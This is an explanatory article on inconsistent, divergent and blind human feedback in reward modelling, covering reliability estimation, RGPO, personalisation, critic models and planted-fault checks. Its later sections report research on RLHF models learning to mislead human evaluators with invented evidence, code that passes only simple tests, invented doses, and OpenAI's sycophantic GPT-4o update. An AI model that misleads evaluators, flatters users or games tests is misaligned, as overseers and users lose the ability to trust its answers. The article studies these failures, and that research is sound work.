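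Drift is a change in a person's standard over time. Slips raise scores about as often as they lower them, while drift moves most scores in one direction. Suppose a critic scores ten old outputs again, and nine of the scores fall. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least nine of the ten changes would go the same way only about 2% of the time. The test has to use old outputs because scores for live behaviour can also fall when the policy changes and people compare its current behaviour with what it usually does.

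Judgements are incoherent when they are inconsistent with one another. For example, someone may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward can reproduce all three choices, because A would need a higher reward than itself. Researchers can test for such cycles by asking for all three comparisons. A person who chooses at random produces a cycle a quarter of the time. A person with a clear ranking who gets each choice right 90% of the time still produces one in 9% of cases, so the researcher should ask again and see whether the cycle recurs. Swapping the order of two answers, or rewording a request without changing its meaning, also reveals incoherent judgements.

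Identifying stable disagreement between critics requires measuring how often each critic repeats their own marks and how often the critics agree with each other. If two equally careful critics differ only because of slips, the two rates should be about the same. If each repeats 90% of their own marks but they agree with each other on only 40%, they have different standards.

Critics who disagree may share a view of what makes a good answer but interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each could apply their own meaning with perfect consistency. To find such differences, researchers have to interview the annotators or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

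As a basic check for slips, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 10,000 judgements cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. The cost roughly doubles for a thorough study, which includes a second session one or two weeks later, reworded items and interviews.

### Cobot and its 254 teachers

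Isbell, Shelton and colleagues ran into several of these problems when they let the users of LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people chatted, train a program called Cobot (*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, 2000). Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as quoting the sports pages, starting a word game, introducing two users or staying silent. Any user could reward or punish it with a command. Playful gestures such as hugging or spanking Cobot also counted, but less.

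In five months, 254 users gave Cobot 3,171 rewards and punishments, an average of about 12 each, though a handful gave far more. The designers estimated the value of each action separately for each user rather than pooling the feedback, and Cobot combined the estimates for whoever was in the room.

Cobot learned separately for each user, partly because users clearly had different tastes. A pooled learner would also have had to learn from very little data that it mattered who was present. Finally, pooling would have let the few most active users determine how Cobot behaved towards everyone else.

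Cobot learned suitable behaviour for users with clear preferences, and it behaved noticeably differently when its most dedicated teachers were present. Many other users showed no clear preference for any action. Some users' preferences depended on the social situation, so feedback that looks inconsistent may follow a pattern that isn't recorded in the data.

Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward, the usual measure of success, was inadequate and perhaps inappropriate for Cobot. Users grew bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback. The algorithm also applied some feedback to the wrong action. When a user rewarded one of Cobot's older, fixed replies, the algorithm credited the last action that Cobot had chosen by itself.

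### Conflicting ratings of harm

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, using one definition based on pairs of similar items and another based on whole themes. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific scored requests from 0 to 100 by how harmful it would be to answer them.

Under the first definition, a person is inconsistent if they score two similar items at least 15 points apart, which happened in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. Both figures probably overstate inconsistency. About half of the inconsistent PRISM pairs had the same prompt but different answers, which may have deserved different scores. The PluriHarms analysis used seven pairs of requests, and the researchers themselves considered one request more harmful than the other in four of them.

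The stricter comparisons are more convincing. For the three PluriHarms pairs that contained the same request in different words, 17% of the scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

PRISM reports 44 cases in which a person scored the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that the annotator had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. For example, one person scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

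The second definition covers whole themes, such as privacy or self-harm. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five ratings, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance of an equally large random set of that person's ratings

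A value near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests, and a value near 0 means their ratings within the theme are similar.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. The paper's headline result is that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. If so, the verdicts on those requests depend on whose ratings the engineers keep.

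The appendix describes a smaller effect. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and called a request harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms (about 11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together, the two counts make up 18.7% of requests, so the headline figure may combine them. Similarly, the 13-point figure is the gap between the two halves, so leaving out one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

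The ratio can also count a careful annotator as inconsistent. Requests about privacy can range from hiding one's own address to finding someone else's. An annotator who scores the first request at 5 and the second at 95 has a high variance within the theme, while one who scores both at 80 has none. The ratio also doesn't show that the stricter half of the annotators was right.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, sex, ethnicity, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures had at most a small effect on how consistent an annotator was. In their statistical model, differences between annotators accounted for about 11% of the unexplained variance in the ratio, and differences between themes for about 51%. Recruiting a different kind of annotator would therefore do little, and reviewing the themes that produce erratic ratings may be more useful than excluding people.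 They also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a proxy reward model.

### Estimating reliability without the right answers

Repeated items show how consistent each annotator is. Another approach compares annotators with one another and needs no repeats. Their reliability has to be judged against the right answers, but finding those answers depends on knowing which annotators are reliable. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a solution to this problem for medical records, where several clinicians may have recorded different answers to the same question.

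Their algorithm alternates between the two unknowns. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each choose the better summary in the same 20 pairs. They all agree on 10 pairs. Ana and Ben outvote Cleo on 6, and Ana and Ben each lose 2 votes to the other two. A simplified version of the algorithm works like this:

1. Assume that the majority is always right. Ana and Ben are then right 18 times out of 20, or 90% of the time, and Cleo 14 times, or 70%.
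2. Use these rates to calculate how likely each majority verdict is to be right. When Ana and Ben outvote Cleo, the odds are 9 × 9 / (7/3), or about 35 to 1, which is 97%. When Ana and Cleo outvote Ben, Ana's vote and Ben's cancel out, and Cleo's leaves 70%.
3. Recalculate everyone's accuracy, this time crediting each vote with its probability of being right. Cleo's drops to 65%, because some of the votes she won are now in doubt.
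4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. Ana and Ben end up at about 89% and Cleo at 63%.

The verdict has a 97% chance of being right when Cleo is outvoted, but only a 63% chance when she is on the winning side of a two-to-one vote. A simple majority vote would treat the two cases the same.

The full method estimates a table of error rates for each annotator instead of a single accuracy. For each possible right answer, the table gives the probability of each answer the annotator could give, so it can describe someone who usually says "tie" when a choice is difficult.

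*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) used the same kind of alternation to extend Advise, the algorithm that weighs marks by the consistency C, to several teachers. The learner played Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid with eight simulated teachers, whose values of C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each teacher commented on about a fifth of the actions. The algorithm's estimates of C converged to the true values, and the learner did better than both a learner that assumed C = 0.8 for every teacher and a learner without teachers.

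A teacher whose marks were mostly wrong (C = 0.2) was about as useful as one whose marks were mostly right (C = 0.8). But reversing a hostile teacher's marks only works if the learner can tell which kind of teacher it has. Agreement among teachers isn't enough to tell, because the same marks would be just as likely if every supposedly right answer were wrong and every C were replaced by 1 − C.

Yamagata and colleagues' learner also used the game's rewards as evidence, so wins and losses showed which teachers were reliable. Human judgements of writing usually have no such outside check. An algorithm that starts from the majority vote, as in the example with Ana, Ben and Cleo, will normally settle on the answer that the majority is right.

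### Weighting training pairs by reliability

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's approach to language models in a method called RGPO (Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization). Annotators compare two answers, and their judgements become "A", "B" or "tie". The algorithm estimates a 3 × 3 table of error rates for each annotator and, for each pair of answers, the probability that each label is correct. It then uses the most probable label for training, or discards the pair if that label is "tie".

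RGPO also reduces the influence of disputed pairs. It gives each annotator a reliability score q, the average of their chances of being right when the true answer is A, B or a tie. For each pair, it ignores the people who voted for a tie and adds up the scores on each side. If P is the winning or losing side's share of the total, the agreement is

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

This is 1 for a unanimous verdict and 0 for an even split. The training loss for the pair is then multiplied by

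½ (tanh(s / λ) + 1)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1, and λ controls how quickly the weight increases with agreement. With λ = 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88. A three-to-two vote among equally reliable annotators has a weight of 0.51, so it still counts more than half as much.

Huang, Zong and colleagues tested RGPO on two datasets of human comparisons. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and they used 11,824 from HelpSteer2. They added RGPO to DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, and trained two fairly small models. The table shows each model's win rate on Arena-Hard, where a language model is the judge.

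| Training data and method | Llama-3-8B, standard | Llama-3-8B, with RGPO | Qwen2.5-7B, standard | Qwen2.5-7B, with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.9% | – | 74.4% | – |
| MultiPref, DPO | 43.7% | 46.6% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 36.1% | 37.6% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 51.9% | 53.1% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 35.0% | 36.7% | 74.8% | 76.9% |
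| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 6.1% | 26.1% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 40.0% | 41.8% | 76.4% | 78.5% |

Most of the gains are one to three points. The largest were with SimPO on HelpSteer2, where training made both models worse and RGPO only reduced the decline. Across these results and two measures from another benchmark, RGPO improved 32 of 36 scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount.

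The reliability estimates seem to matter more than the weights. In tests with DPO and Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, the weights alone gave 42.5% on Arena-Hard, slightly worse than standard DPO, and the estimates alone gave 45.4%. One reason may be that the estimates remove more doubtful pairs. RGPO classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for ordinary averaging. Dropping the pairs annotators felt least confident about gave 45.2%, about half of RGPO's full gain.

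HelpSteer2 doesn't record who made each judgement, so the researchers treated all the judgements listed first as one annotator's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. They found systematic differences between the positions. But since RGPO helped even without real annotator identities, some of its benefit may come from handling disputed pairs more cautiously, which doesn't require knowing which annotators are reliable.

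### Six critics who want short answers and four who want long ones

The main objection to these methods is that they assume one right answer. Suppose ten critics judge an assistant carefully, but six like terse answers and four like detailed ones. They might give these scores out of ten:

| Answer | Each of the six | Each of the four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 9 | 3 | 6.6 |
| 150 words | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
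| 300 words | 2 | 9 | 4.8 |

The 150-word answer has the highest average score, although it is no critic's first choice. It may be a reasonable compromise if everyone finds it acceptable. If the critics gave it lower scores of 6 and 5, its average would be 5.6 and the 50-word answer would rank first.

Pairwise comparisons by the same ten people give a different result. The 50-word answer beats the 150-word answer by six votes to four, and the 150-word answer beats the 300-word answer by the same margin. A policy trained on these preferences learns to give everyone short answers.

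Using a smaller panel for each comparison makes the critics look inconsistent, even when none of them has changed their mind. If the engineers choose five of the ten at random each time, the long answer wins the vote 26% of the time and the short one 74%.

Weighting critics by their estimated reliability further reduces the influence of a minority with different tastes. Suppose six of ten critics prefer short answers and four prefer long ones. Length decides three comparisons in ten, and in those each critic follows their own taste 90% of the time. In the other seven, one answer is plainly better, and each critic recognises it 90% of the time. If the algorithm takes the majority's taste as correct, it estimates the six critics' reliability at about 0.9 and the other four's at about 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The next time all ten vote by taste, it calculates odds of 9⁶ / (0.66 / 0.34)⁴,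 or about 37,000 to 1, that the short answer is better, even though the vote was six to four.

RGPO would still give this pair a weight of about 0.54 instead of 0.88 because the critics are divided, but it would train the model to prefer the short answer. Huang, Zong and colleagues describe the hidden true preference as a statistical summary, not the one objectively correct answer, yet the training treats it as correct.

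The bias grows if the algorithm also selects which annotators to query. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe methods that choose the annotators whose answers should be most informative. If such a method rates the four annotators as unreliable, it will query them less, and the data will contain even fewer of their preferences.

Repeated questions would protect the four critics by showing that each is as consistent as the other six. A critic's judgements deserve less trust if they change when a question is repeated, but disagreement with other people shows only that the judgements are unusual.

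### Responses to stable disagreement

Engineers can model people separately. Liu and colleagues describe a simple version in which everyone shares the same reward r, and each annotator has a reliability β:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r_A − r_B)))

With β = 0 the person is guessing, and with a high β they nearly always choose the answer with the higher reward. But β doesn't solve the problem of the ten critics, because the model still assumes everyone wants the same thing. Some versions let β depend on the type of request, so a person can be reliable about medicine and unreliable about law.

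A personalised reward model also lets the reward differ from person to person. Liu and colleagues present one in which the reward is vᵀΘφ, where φ is a list of numbers describing the answer, v is a list describing the person, and Θ is a table of weights learned from everyone. vᵀΘ gives the person's weight for each feature of the answer. All ten critics could have a positive weight for accuracy, while the six have a negative weight for length and the four a positive one. This approach relies on the assumption that people differ in only a few ways, which lets it use data from some users to predict the preferences of others.

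The drawback is that the system needs data about each person. If a user follows their taste in length 80% of the time, the majority of five comparisons will match that taste 94% of the time. But users differ in many other ways, and most will give little feedback, as Cobot's users did. Engineers could model groups instead, which needs less data per person but is less accurate for people who don't fit their group.

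A personalised model can also fit noise as if it were a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that engineers should first check whether annotators have stable preferences to model. Personalisation lets an assistant write a short email for one user and a long one for another, but it can't settle disagreements between people who have to share one result, such as which shelf a household robot should put a book on.

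A second response is to keep the spread of judgements with a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores instead of a single number. For the 50-word answer, it would predict that 60% of people would give it 9 and 40% would give it 3. The policy still has to produce one answer. It writes 150 words if it maximises the average score, and 50 if it maximises the number of people it pleases. It could also ask the user which they prefer, but that adds an extra question.

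Keeping the spread of scores requires several judgements of each output and a rule for using them. Liu and colleagues call the choice of target the central challenge, and list the average person, a subgroup, an individual and a robust compromise as possible targets. Annotators also need to repeat some of their ratings so that disagreement between people can be separated from individual slips. The ideal scores of 9 and 3 for the short answer have a variance of 8.6. If each person's repeated scores had a variance of 2, the total would be 10.6, and an engineer could use the repeats to work out how much of it was noise.

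The last response is to settle the disagreement in written guidelines. An organisation might tell its annotators to prefer answers under 100 words unless the user asks for more. All ten critics can then apply the same rule, and one who still prefers a long answer has probably made a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend replacing vague words such as "helpful" with specific criteria and examples.

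Guidelines cost little to apply and make sense when the organisation has good reason to insist on one answer, such as including the dose in every medical summary. But a rule favouring short answers reflects the preference of whoever wrote it. The four critics' tastes disappear from the data, and users who share those tastes still get answers they don't like. No guidelines cover every case, so annotators will still disagree about how to apply them.

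### Compatible critiques and conflicting scores

Written critiques can make some of these choices unnecessary, because two people may give different scores without wanting different things. Suppose one doctor gives a patient summary 4 out of 10 and writes, "The dose is missing." Another gives it 8 and writes, "Clear wording, and the right warning about side effects." Both comments can be right. The average score of 6 would not show that a model can satisfy both doctors by adding the dose and keeping the wording.

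Conversely, critics can give the same score but disagree about what is wrong. Two doctors might both give a summary a 6, one because it lists too many side effects and the other because it lists too few. A reliability model would count their agreement as evidence that both are accurate, and a proxy reward model would learn to give the summary a 6. But the only obvious revisions, adding or removing side effects, would each please one doctor and annoy the other.

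Whether two critiques are compatible therefore depends on the changes they ask for. A direct test is to write one revision that follows both, show it to both critics and see whether both scores rise. This requires another round of judgements. A language model could look for contradictions with less human effort, but it might hide a real conflict by writing a revision that partly follows each critique. In the example of the ten critics, that could mean another 150-word answer.

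Critiques can also reveal the conditions behind a preference. One of the six might write, "Too long to read on my phone", and one of the four, "I need the reasons to explain this to my manager." These people may want different lengths only because their situations differ, so a model that knows what an answer is for could satisfy both without a separate profile for each. The preferences of Cobot's users also changed with who else was in the room, but their rewards and punishments didn't show why.

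## Critics who cannot see the fault

Critics can all miss the same fault, and the data then lack even the warning that disagreement would give. Suppose a language model summarises a patient's notes and gives a dose of 250 mg where the notes prescribe 500 mg. Ten doctors review the summary without seeing the notes. All ten approve it because the wording is clear and 250 mg is a plausible dose.

More critics help only if some of them could notice the fault. If each doctor has the notes but independently overlooks the wrong dose 30% of the time, the chance that five doctors all miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Now suppose that in a share u of faulty summaries, nobody can see the fault. The chance that n critics all miss it is then

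u + (1 − u) × 0.3ⁿ

With u = 0.1, this is 37% for one critic and 10.2% for five, and it never falls below 10%. Methods that estimate reliability from agreement would rate the ten doctors in the first example as highly reliable.

### Fixing a fault or hiding it

Suppose the model writes four summaries of the same notes. One gives the right dose, one wrongly gives 250 mg, and two leave the dose out. Doctors who don't have the notes approve the first two and reject the others. GRPO gives both approved summaries an advantage of +1 and both rejected ones −1, so training rewards the wrong dose as much as the right one. If inventing a plausible dose is easier than finding the real one in long notes, the model will invent doses more often and receive more reward for doing so.

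Falling human scores can reveal over-optimisation against a proxy reward model, but here the human scores rise too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy against a stand-in for human approval. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Both tasks had known solutions, so the researchers could check the judgements.

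| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

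The share of correct outputs hardly changed. In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than chance. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The programs contained fewer of the common errors that people look for, but they were harder to read and often failed on difficult inputs.

The design of the programming reward encouraged this, since a program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests available. But Wen and colleagues chose that reward because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The reward agreed with a person's judgement almost as well as two people agreed with each other. Evaluators missed some of these faults only because their time was limited, since people without a time limit had established the right answers to the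 questions.

### Learning every night from users' reactions

In the preprint *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (November 2026) studied a policy that keeps learning from its users, all of whom were simulated. The study covers 127 training runs of 14 days to a year, with two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B.

Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day the model attempted 30 shopping tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and each night the model trained to reproduce those attempts. Kongsilp compared five judges. The table shows average scores out of 100 on separate test tasks after 14 days, with simulated users who reacted plainly to the outcome. The models started at about 13.

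| Judge | What it used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The simulated user's praise or complaint, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with feedback | The same, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| Separate reader | The request and the user's reaction, but not the outcome | 39.7 |
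| No training | – | 14.2 |

(The reader's score comes from a later experiment, in which the true outcome gave 62.0.)

Models that graded their own work improved for about a week and then declined. Five of them, which also received the user's words, ran for a year and ended with an average score of 5. The only year-long run that learned from true outcomes ended at 61.

Kongsilp then made the simulated users more realistic, so that some were polite about failures. In one case the model had bought nothing, and the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second version of the reader gave this message the top score. Three of the five runs with this reader learned from such reactions on the first night, fell to scores of 0–3 the next day and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

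A run could collapse this quickly because a model with a separate reader learned from at most six attempts on its first night, so one failure could make up most of the training. Across three versions of the reader, seven of 20 runs learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended at 0–3. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or higher.

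The models also had a very simple skill to learn, which was to buy something at all. Untrained models did so in only 19% of the test tasks and models trained on true outcomes in 99%, but the trained models' purchases matched the requests no better. Models in the collapsed runs had mostly stopped buying. A subtler skill might not disappear after one bad night of training.

The third version of the reader learned from a reaction only if it was a clear verdict. After 14 days, four of its five runs scored 53–60, close to the 63 for runs that learned from true outcomes, while the fifth learned from one polite give-up and fell to 0. By day 60, the other four had fallen to 9–22. Only 2–10% of their lessons were failures, but they had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the true-outcome runs.

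Kongsilp doesn't know why the gains faded. The scarcity of lessons may be the reason, although runs with even fewer lessons kept their gains for 14 days in an earlier experiment. Limiting a run with true outcomes to two lessons a day would test this explanation.

The simulated shoppers knew whether a purchase was right, so the reader could in principle have recognised every failure from an honest reaction. That was impossible in a second setting, τ²-bench, where the model worked in customer service and another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the customers. The customers saw the conversation but not the database that recorded whether the model had done what they asked. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked the model warmly, although it hadn't completed the task.

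The reader understood these thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Training on customers' reactions reduced the larger model's success rate on all test tasks from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training on true outcomes also reduced it, to 13%, perhaps because about three quarters of the successes came from airline tasks and the model lost skill elsewhere. With three runs per judge, the difference between 4% and 13% wasn't statistically significant. The contrast was clearer on the airline tasks, where success rose from 28% to 35% with true outcomes and fell from 25% to 2% with customers' reactions.

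### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in late April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

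A user who receives enthusiastic support for a bad decision may sincerely rate the answer highly, because the consequences come later. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks also partly missed this fault. Before the launch, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared ratings, preferences and usage, and these users seemed to like it. Its other evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let doubts like the testers' block a launch.

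The account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment, with no experiment to separate the causes.

### Models that point out faults

Confirming a fault is often easier than finding it. A doctor who reads a long summary may not notice that a warning is missing, but can check the notes in seconds once someone mentions it. The main remedy for faults that critics miss is therefore a model that suggests where to look.

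In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to find as many faults as possible in summaries of long passages, and showed some of them eight critiques written by a model. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more faults than the rest.

To test whether critics with the model's help were simply accepting more false critiques, the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Critics found the flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The summaries' writers judged 71% of the assisted critics' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the others, so the additional critiques were about as good as the rest. But Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models could recognise flawed answers without explaining the flaw, which leaves a human critic with no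 explanation to check.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs, describe each one, and then rate several critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors knew about at least one bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it. OpenAI trained a critic, CriticGPT, on these ratings.

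CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed code without help, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported far more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Longer critiques found more real bugs but also raised more false alarms, and the researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training.

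Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT by itself, with fewer false alarms. This fits how they worked, since they often kept or deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. Deleting comments removes false alarms but can't reveal a bug the model missed.

CriticGPT also found faults in ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who could see the critique rated the answer substantially lower in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the effect of reading the critique, since CriticGPT had already picked out the more suspicious answers. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on the improved reviews, but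 assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy.

### Weaker results with newer models

More recent experiments have found smaller benefits. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on knowledge, reading long documents and detecting deception. The people answered questions instead of critiquing answers, but critics also need to be able to recognise when the model is wrong.

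GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the human majority on 49.9%. The majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, less than a third of the model's errors, so even a perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would have reached 77.8%. The researchers' rule, which used each side's confidence, reached 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

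Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model had little confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on a test of 122. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when they were wrong. The researchers conclude that people mainly adopted correct suggestions and rarely caught the model's mistakes.

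Researching a model's answers doesn't necessarily help people spot its errors. In one of the two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people knew that a model was usually but not always right, and became more confident in its answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, showing people arguments for both possible answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. The paper's reanalysis of earlier, more encouraging data suggests that people had done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

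A better display can help reviewers find faults without giving them an opinion to copy. *ExCritique* (2026) presents a visual tool for reviewing large numbers of AI-written explanations. In a short controlled study, people found more problematic explanations with it than with a simpler tool.

### When the helper's errors become the critic's

The main objection to model helpers is that they can replace many people's separate mistakes with one shared mistake. McAleese and colleagues themselves warn that critic models may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which could make the trained policy worse.

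Suppose five doctors review a summary without help, and each independently misses a fault 40% of the time. All five miss it only about 1% of the time. Now suppose they have a helper that misses 10% of faults, and they look only where it points. Each doctor now misses 10% of faults instead of 40%, but they all miss the same ones, so the chance that the whole group misses a fault rises from about 1% to 10%.

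Sharing a critique might narrow the range of reviewers' opinions. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers rated a research paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 after reading the same AI-written critique. The original reviewers, who wrote their own critiques, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With four people in each group, the narrower spread may be chance, and nobody knows the right score. But an engineer who measured only agreement would conclude that the AI critique had made the reviewers more reliable.

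People also have reasons to leave a model's errors alone. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who corrected labels that a model had filled in. They showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors when this saved them work, and those who viewed AI more favourably left more errors uncorrected. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

Adding more helpers doesn't solve the problem if they are alike. Tayal and colleagues report that when language models with the same biases debate an answer, they tend to agree without adding new information.

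### Checks against known faults

Researchers can respond to the objection by planting faults and measuring how often critics and their helpers miss them. OpenAI did this in its experiments with inserted bugs and misleading summaries.

*EduPanel* (2026) applies the check to people who work with an AI judge. Experts verified the judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, but changed their own ratings for only 21% and 17%, respectively. A training set containing only the ratings would therefore lose much of what the experts noticed.

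Planted faults also make it possible to estimate how many real ones critics miss. Suppose the same experts reject 15% of ordinary assessments. If a share e of these contains an error, then

0.44e + 0.10(1 − e) = 0.15

which gives an e of about 15%. But this assumes that natural errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. If experts catch only 20% of natural errors, the same calculation gives 50%. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs differed considerably from a model's natural errors. People can also plant only the kinds of fault they can think of, so a perfect score on planted faults doesn't rule out a kind that nobody has considered.

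### Tests that can be executed

An automated test doesn't depend on anyone noticing the fault. Running a program shows whether it produces the right output, and a script could compare the dose in a patient summary with the dose in the notes. In τ²-bench, a database check identified the failures that customers had thanked the model for.

Running tests can also improve critiques. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) presents a system that simulates behavioural experiments before critiquing their designs. The system found 49 serious problems that a version without simulations missed, but it missed 11 that the other version found. Four of the paper's own authors rated the critiques.

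However, a test covers only what its designers thought to check. Wen and colleagues' programs passed the simple tests and failed harder ones, so the policy had learned to pass the tests instead of solving the problem. Tayal and colleagues note that even when a test detects a failure, a model may misidentify the cause and recommend the wrong repair in its critique. Many qualities, such as whether a summary will reassure a frightened patient, have no executable test.

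### Critics who may abstain

A critic who can't judge something should be able to abstain. A doctor without the patient's notes could approve a summary's wording and mark the dose "not checked". Training then wouldn't reward an invented dose, but it also wouldn't reward a correct one until someone checked it against the notes.

Kongsilp's third reader applied the same principle to users' reactions. It estimated the probability that a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and abstained if this was below 0.80. Sarcasm, silence, thanks for the effort and remarks such as "I guess that'll do" were not supposed to count. It scored the remaining reactions, but abstained if its confidence in the score was below 0.70.

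On 2,622 recorded reactions from the simulated shoppers, this version mistook 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. It also accepted fewer plain approvals, 59% instead of 70%. Suppose a day brings ten plain approvals and 20 polite give-ups or complaints. The previous version would accept about seven successes and three failures, so roughly 31% of the lessons would be wrong. The new version would accept about six successes and 0.2 failures, so about 3% would be wrong.

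This test favoured the newer reader, because Kongsilp built that reader after seeing the older one fail, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to one of the misread reactions. A larger model isn't an easy solution either. Qwen3-32B, which labelled the reader's training data, misread as approval about half of the politely unhappy reactions it had written.

Abstaining also requires someone to recognise that a verdict is unreliable. The τ²-bench customers expressed clear satisfaction, and the reader gave the top score, with a confidence of 0.99, to the thanks for the flights that were never cancelled. Kongsilp recommends trusting a verdict only when the user can check the result, and suggests learning from what users do later, such as returning a product or repeating a request. A customer who finds the flights still booked a week later will probably ask again, and the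 system could then discard the lesson it learned from the first conversation.
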